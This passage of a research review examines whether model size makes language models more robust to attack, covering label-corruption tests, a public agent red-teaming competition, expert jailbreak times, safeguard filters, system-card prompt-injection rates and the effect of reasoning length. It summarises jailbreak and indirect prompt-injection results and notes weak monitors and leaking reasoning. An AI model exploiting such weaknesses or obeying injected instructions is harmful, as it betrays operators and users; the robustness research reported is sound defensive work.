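In simulations with heavy-tailed noise and other departures from the ideal conditions, the tolerated change grew as $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted $m^{0.5}$. The paper leaves open whether the relation extends to ordinary attention and deep models.

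### Twenty-one models with corrupted examples

The researchers tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a few example texts labelled safe or unsafe and asked it to classify a new text. They then flipped some of the examples' labels. The tolerated corruption is the largest share of flipped labels at which a model still classified more than 70% of new texts correctly. The table gives the results for the chat versions of Qwen2.5.

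| Parameters | Head dimension | Layers | Accuracy with correct labels (8 examples) | Tolerated corruption, 4 examples | Tolerated corruption, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 84% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 97% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 98% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

With eight examples, tolerated corruption rose from 0.44 to 0.51 as the head dimension doubled between the two smallest models. The theorem predicts an increase, but this one is only 16%, while a square-root law predicts 41%. Some of the increase may reflect better ordinary accuracy, as *Bigger Is Safer* acknowledges. The smallest model began 14 points above the 70% threshold and the next one 27 points above it, so the larger model could lose more accuracy before it counted as failing.

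The model with 3 billion parameters did better than the one with 7 billion in both tests. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's greater depth, and propose measuring capacity as the head dimension times the number of layers. By that measure, the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters have the same capacity, but the larger one tolerated much more corruption with four examples and slightly less with eight.

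High tolerance can also mean that a model makes little use of the examples. Once more than half of the labels are wrong, the examples as a whole point to the opposite of the right answer. A model that still gets over 70% right must be relying partly on what it had learned about safe and unsafe texts before seeing the prompt. The researchers found a clear case in a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive, where the smallest model seemed robust because flipped labels hardly affected its answers. The same explanation could apply to any tolerance above 0.5 in the table. Ignoring bad examples is useful if the attacker controls them, but it is not the mechanism in the theorem, which assumes that the model learns the task from its prompt.

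In the other families, all the BLOOM and OPT models and the small Pythia models did the task too poorly to test. Their accuracy was below 70% even with correct labels, so they tolerated almost no corruption. Across all 21 models, accuracy with correct labels correlated at 0.90 with the amount of corruption tolerated, which leaves little of the variation for capacity alone to explain.

In all three families with usable results, the largest usable model was less robust than a smaller one when given four examples. The two Qwen2.5 models are one such pair. In the other two families, Cerebras-GPT tolerated 0.20 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.30 with 590 million, and Pythia tolerated 0.22 with 6.9 billion and 0.31 with 1.4 billion. The Pythia result is the least informative, because the larger model classified only 71% of texts correctly with every label intact, and a loss of just over one point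 put it below the threshold.

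## Whether the largest deployed models resist attack better

The Pythia and Qwen2.5 models that Howe and colleagues attacked had at most 14 billion parameters. The most capable models in public use are probably much larger, but developers often keep their sizes secret. For example, the news report *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter counts of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as undisclosed. Researchers therefore usually compare robustness with capability, measured by scores on difficult tests. Capability is a poor substitute for size because it also depends on data, training and how long a model reasons before it answers.

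More capable models tend to be slightly harder to attack, and some of the best results of 2026 came from the most capable models available. But developers have also given some of these models extra safety training and added separate programs that screen requests and answers. The evidence that these protections help is much stronger than the evidence that size does.

### A public competition with 22 models

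In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to read files or buy things. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their operators' rules, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The agents used 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated settings, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

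Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded, and they got every model to commit all 44 types of violation. Direct attacks, made through the user's own messages, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile instructions are in material the agent reads, succeeded in 27.1%. Such material includes emails, documents and code repositories, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a later competition about indirect attacks.

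The organizers then built a fixed test from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. A single attempt caused 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten attempts caused nearly all of them in most models. The test partly guarantees this result, because it includes up to five attacks that had already succeeded against each model in each setting. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, were also highly vulnerable.

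The most direct evidence about size comes from comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. According to the paper, GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large and more capable, but not proportionally more robust. Attacks that worked on one tended to work on the other, and the same was true of two Claude models. Related models therefore seem to share weaknesses even when one is much larger. By contrast, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.

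The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the competition's attacks to measure how closely robustness follows capability. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, with more capable models slightly more robust. If the calculation covers the same 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.7. The data suggest that capability is a poor predictor of a model's robustness, but they do not rule out an effect.

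*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) also found that parameter count did not predict robustness across ten models. Attacks succeeded every time against models with 12 billion and 675 billion parameters, and 42% of the time against the most resistant model, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak, an attack that makes a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The experts have found universal jailbreaks, which work across many such requests, for every system they have tested.

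The time they needed has risen sharply for some systems. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got one system to produce answers about biological misuse. Getting such answers from another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute does not name the two systems or give their sizes, so this 40-fold difference does not by itself rule out size as a cause.

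*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Size cannot explain this 30-fold difference, because the model had the same number of parameters throughout. Davies attributes it to the developer's investment in protecting the model against particular kinds of misuse. Jailbreak times also varied widely across recent models from different developers, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

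Both Davies and the institute's report conclude that safeguards have improved mainly because developers invested in them, not because models became more capable. Both rely on the same team's tests and the same competition, so their findings are not independent. Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledges. It depends on which attacks the experts already know, and experts become more skilled with practice.

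### Filters around the network

An attack on a deployed model usually tests several programs at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models share one network but have different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards flag a request on certain topics, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, but those sessions matter most in a test of dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the latest versions.

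When a filter stops an attack, the model may look robust for reasons unrelated to its size. A more powerful model can also be easier to attack than a weaker one. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a monitoring program less capable than the model it checks may not be able to interpret everything the model does.

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures on prompt injection from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat later did the same for Opus 4.8:

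| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success without safeguards | Attack success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | 0% | not reported |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The first two rows describe the same network. The success rate of attacks on it ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the environment it was working in, a wider range than in most comparisons between models. Safeguards reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70% in the coding test, but reduced those on Opus 4.6 by only about a quarter in the graphical interface.

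Written instructions can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled such requests better on claude.ai, where it receives standing safety instructions, than when developers used it without them. A comparison of two products may therefore reflect differences in their instructions as well as in their networks.

### How the leading models performed in 2026

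By mid-2026, the best models resisted prompt injection much better than most models in the 2025 competition had. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are more capable than Opus 4.8 and did better, as one would expect if size or capability helped. But Opus 5, the next model in the Opus line, had the lowest rate of all, so it improved on Opus 4.8 at least as much as Fable and Mythos did. Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little, since Fable and Mythos share a network and still differed by 0.2 points.

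Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, this result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

A fixed set of attacks can also understate how often an attacker who adapts to the model will succeed. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that the Gray Swan test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and that single attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. In the coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model on 7.03% of single attempts, 14 times as often. The settings differ, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap, but image classifiers have also proved less robust when researchers replaced standard attacks with adapted ones.

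The new test replaced an older one on which, according to TechFeed, Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. Results from the two tests are not comparable. An earlier report, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, gives attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, while rates against some competitors reached 92%. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower actual rate suggests that the model was very resistant in some scenarios and easy to break in others.

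More capable models did not improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 resisted attack about as well as Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview, scoring between them on coding and computer-use safety tests. But its result on Gray Swan's benchmark was the best at the time. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives more weight to the unfavorable results. It argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection and that the card's headline was too reassuring. It also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar declines. Anthropic reports that a later version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also reports that Sonnet 5, from a less capable product line, resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor.

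Tests by outsiders allow a fairer comparison between developers. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested one leading model from each of four developers under identical conditions, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Being at the frontier therefore did not guarantee even modest protection. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that uses only defenses other developers already have in place, so by FAR.AI's account, developers could strengthen the weaker systems with existing methods.

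### Time spent reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more computation but adds no parameters, so it could make the newest models more robust even if their size made no difference.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attack better when they reason for longer. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. The paper also reports important exceptions, including settings in which extra reasoning did not make the models more reliable.

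In the 2025 competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was no more robust than Gemini models that do not. The competition's paper concludes that extra computation helps only if the model uses it to deal with the weakness under attack.

Smaller models can also benefit. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, a reply to the OpenAI study, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) made smaller open models, including Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning, more robust by controlling how long they reasoned. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

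One reason may be that each reasoning step is another chance to reveal forbidden information. Suppose each step has an independent 0.1% chance of containing it. The chance that it appears somewhere is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. If the attacker sees only the final answer, the model can still leave the information out of that answer, and the extra steps give the model more opportunity to recognize the attack. The same model with the same reasoning budget can therefore be safer in a product that hides its reasoning than in one that shows it.

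*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that reasoning helps some models much more than others because extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning added more robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training, and differences in model size did not explain the results. If the hypothesis is right, the effect of reasoning depends on how each model was trained, so one cannot simply subtract it when comparing two models.

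### What would isolate the effect of size

In a controlled test, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same safety training and let them reason for the same number of tokens. They would then attack each model directly, without external filters, and adapt the attacks to it. They would also need several training runs at each size to average out chance differences like those Howe and colleagues found.

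The test should also vary safety training and reasoning budget. With four sizes, two levels of safety training and three runs of each combination, a developer would need to train 24 models. It could then test different reasoning budgets on these models without more training. The results would show whether size helps by itself, or only when a model also has strong safety training or time to reason. A second series in which training data increases with size would also be useful, because larger image classifiers gained most when their training data grew too.

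Neither Anthropic's comparisons of Opus, Fable and Mythos nor OpenAI's study of o1-preview and o1-mini meets these conditions. Anthropic compared finished products of undisclosed size, and OpenAI varied reasoning time, not the number of parameters. The Pythia experiments come closer because the models shared training data, but those models were small, were used as classifiers and did not reason before answering. Developers that sell models in several sizes are well placed to run the full test, but outsiders could only interpret the results if the developers also disclosed the models' relative sizes.
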